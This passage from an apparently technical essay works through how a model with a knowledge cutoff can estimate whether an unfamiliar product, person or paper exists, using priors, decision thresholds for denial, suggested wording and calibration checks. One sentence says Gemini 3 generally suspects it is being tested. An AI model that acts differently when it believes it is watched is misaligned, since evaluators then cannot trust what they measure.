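The probability depends more on the priors than on d. If N were 0.2, with O and R still in the ratio of two to one, the probability would be 59%, and if N were 0.05, it would be 87%. Changing d from 0.8 to 0.99 would lower it only from 81% to 75%. A developer who wants better answers about recent products should therefore put more effort into estimating how often the names users mention are real than into measuring d more precisely.

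The table also shows why a dated denial is much safer. "This product does not exist" would be wrong 77% of the time, while "this product did not exist at the end of June" would be wrong 7% of the time. The cutoff is again the end of the model's reliable knowledge.

In a closed historical class, R is 0 and the floor disappears, but age alone does not justify a denial, because the answer still depends on d. If a user asks about an unfamiliar British prime minister of the nineteenth century, and N is 0.1, O is 0.9 and d is 0.999, the probability that the person held the office is 0.0009 / 0.1009, or 0.9%. With the same priors but a d of 0.2, which might suit village festivals of the 1980s, the probability that the festival existed is 0.72 / 0.82, or 88%.

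### What a question reveals about the prior

People usually ask about a thing because they have come across it somewhere. Real things therefore prompt many more questions than imaginary ones, so a question about a thing is evidence that it exists.

Suppose that on 6 December someone mentions Claude Opus 5 to the model whose knowledge ended in June. There is a 91% chance that the series has had a new release since June. If the chance that such a release has this name is 40%, the probability that Opus 5 exists is 36% before accounting for the user's mention of it. Suppose also that 20 in 10,000 users would mention Opus 5 if it existed, and that 1 in 10,000 would mention it because of a rumour or a mistake if it didn't. The mention then multiplies the odds by 20, which raises the probability to 92%. The absence of Opus 5 from the training data doesn't lower this probability, because the data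 wouldn't cover a release after June.

The result still depends on how much time has passed since the cutoff. If only ten days had passed, the chance of a new release would be 14%, and the chance that Opus 5 exists, given the same question, would be 54%.

A question about a name is much weaker evidence that the thing exists when invented names are common. Invented names are likely in tests of hallucination, reference lists written by another language model, fraudulent messages and rumours about expected products. If users mentioned the name equally often whether or not it was real, the probability in the December example would stay at 36%. If a false name were five times as likely to come up as a real one, as it might be in a collection of fake citations, the probability would fall to 10%. The model should base this adjustment on signs in the conversation, such as a reference list with several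 other errors. If it generally suspected that it was being tested, as Gemini 3 does, it would set N too high for nearly all users.

If a user writes the name of a well-known drug with one letter wrong, no drug may have that exact name, but the user probably means the real one, so the useful reply is to suggest the correct spelling. A misspelt software package name may belong to a real and dangerous package, because attackers register names that resemble popular ones. PyPI automatically flags suspicious names when someone creates a project, and it handled more than 2,000 reports of malware in 2025. A coding assistant that doesn't know a package should therefore not deny that it exists, or treat its existence as enough reason to install it.

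### When a denial is worth the risk

Let c be the cost of replying "I don't know of it" or of running a check, and let L be the cost of a false denial. If a correct denial costs nothing, denying has an expected cost of P × L, where P is the probability that the thing exists given silence. The model should deny only when P × L is less than c, which means when

P < c / L

If a false denial is 20 times as bad as admitting ignorance, a model should deny that something exists only when the chance that it exists is below 5%. It should therefore admit ignorance about the product, which has a 77% chance of existing, but it can deny that the prime minister exists, because that chance is only 0.9%.

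The floor, R/(N + R), rules out most denials about classes that are still growing. If nine in ten of the names that users ask about are real, N is 0.1, and the floor is below a 5% threshold only if R, the prior chance that the thing is new, is less than about 0.5%. A flat denial is therefore a mistake even when R is 0.6%, however good the training data is. If half of the names are invented, R can be as high as 2.6%.

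The threshold should fall as checking gets easier. If a false denial is 200 times as bad as having to run a web search, the threshold is 0.5%, and the model should look up even the prime minister before denying that he existed. The threshold should also fall as errors become more serious. A patient who stops taking a newly approved drug because a model called it fake could be badly harmed, so L might be a thousand times c, and the threshold 0.1%.

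Admitting ignorance may cost more when the thing is not real. Someone who is about to swallow a fake medicine needs a clearer answer than someone who is curious about a phone. Let h₀ be the cost of an uncertain reply when the thing is not real and h₁ its cost when it is. The model should then deny when

P < h₀ / (h₀ + L − h₁)

This reduces to c/L if h₀ and h₁ both equal c. With h₀ = 50, h₁ = 1 and L = 100, the threshold is about 34%, so the model would deny much more often unless a better uncertain reply reduced h₀. The model could reply that it has no record of the medicine and that the user should not take it until a pharmacist has confirmed what it is. That protects the user almost as well as a denial, and it is still good advice if the medicine is real.

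Similarly, if wrongly treating a thing as real causes a loss of A, the model should treat it as real only when (1 − P) × A is less than c, which means P is above 1 − c/A. If A is ten times c, P must be above 90%.

### Matching the wording to the probability

With thresholds of 5% and 90%, the wording might change as follows.

| Probability that the thing exists | Suitable wording | Typical case |
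|---|---|---|
| Below 1% | "There was no such prime minister." | A complete historical list |
| 1–5% | "As far as I know, there was no such film, and I would expect to know of it." | A famous kind of thing from long before the cutoff |
| 5–50% | "I have no record of this paper, and the reference may be wrong. Where did you find it?" | A title from an unreliable reference list |
| 50–90% | "I don't know this product, but it may have come out after June 2026, when my information ends." | An unfamiliar recent product |
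| Above 90% | "That is probably newer than my information. What does the announcement say?" | The next version in a regular series |

These sentences are more useful to most people than a percentage, which would look more precise than the guesses behind it. The worked example gave 77%, but reasonable changes to N gave values from 59% to 87%, and the model should use the same sentence for any value in that range. The sentence should also give the most likely reason the model doesn't recognize the thing, so that the user knows whether to search recent news for something that is probably new or go back to the source of a name that is probably wrong.

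A developer can check the wording by collecting questions about things already known to exist or not, sorting the replies by the wording used, and counting how many of the things in each group are real. If 200 replies used the wording for 50–90%, and the model's probabilities for them averaged 77%, about 154 of the things should be real. Chance variation would usually keep the count between 142 and 166. A count of 190 would show that the model's probabilities are too low.

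A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. Suppose 77 of 100 unfamiliar names are real. A model that gives every name a 77% chance of being real is perfectly calibrated, and its average squared error is 0.77 × 0.23, or about 0.177. Another model gives 60 of the names a 95% chance and the other 40 a 50% chance, and 57 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 turn out to be real. This model is also perfectly calibrated, but its average squared error is only about 0.129, because it separates the names that are more likely to be real from the doubtful ones.

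Squared error is a poor way to score very firm denials. If the thing turns out to be real, a model that gave it a 1% chance has a squared error of 0.98, and one that gave it a 0.01% chance has an error of almost 1.00. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, is 4.6 for the 1% estimate and 9.2 for the 0.01% estimate. It is infinite for a model that gave the thing no chance at all. The sentence "there is no such thing" expresses certainty, which this score penalizes heavily when it is wrong, so a developer can use the score to test whether a model is justified in saying it.

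Evaluators should also group results by time since the cutoff. If N stays at 0.1 while R grows from 0.05 soon after release to 0.4 a year or two later, the floor rises from 33% to 80%. A model that passed the calibration test at launch would by then cast doubt on far too many real things, unless it used the current date to update R.
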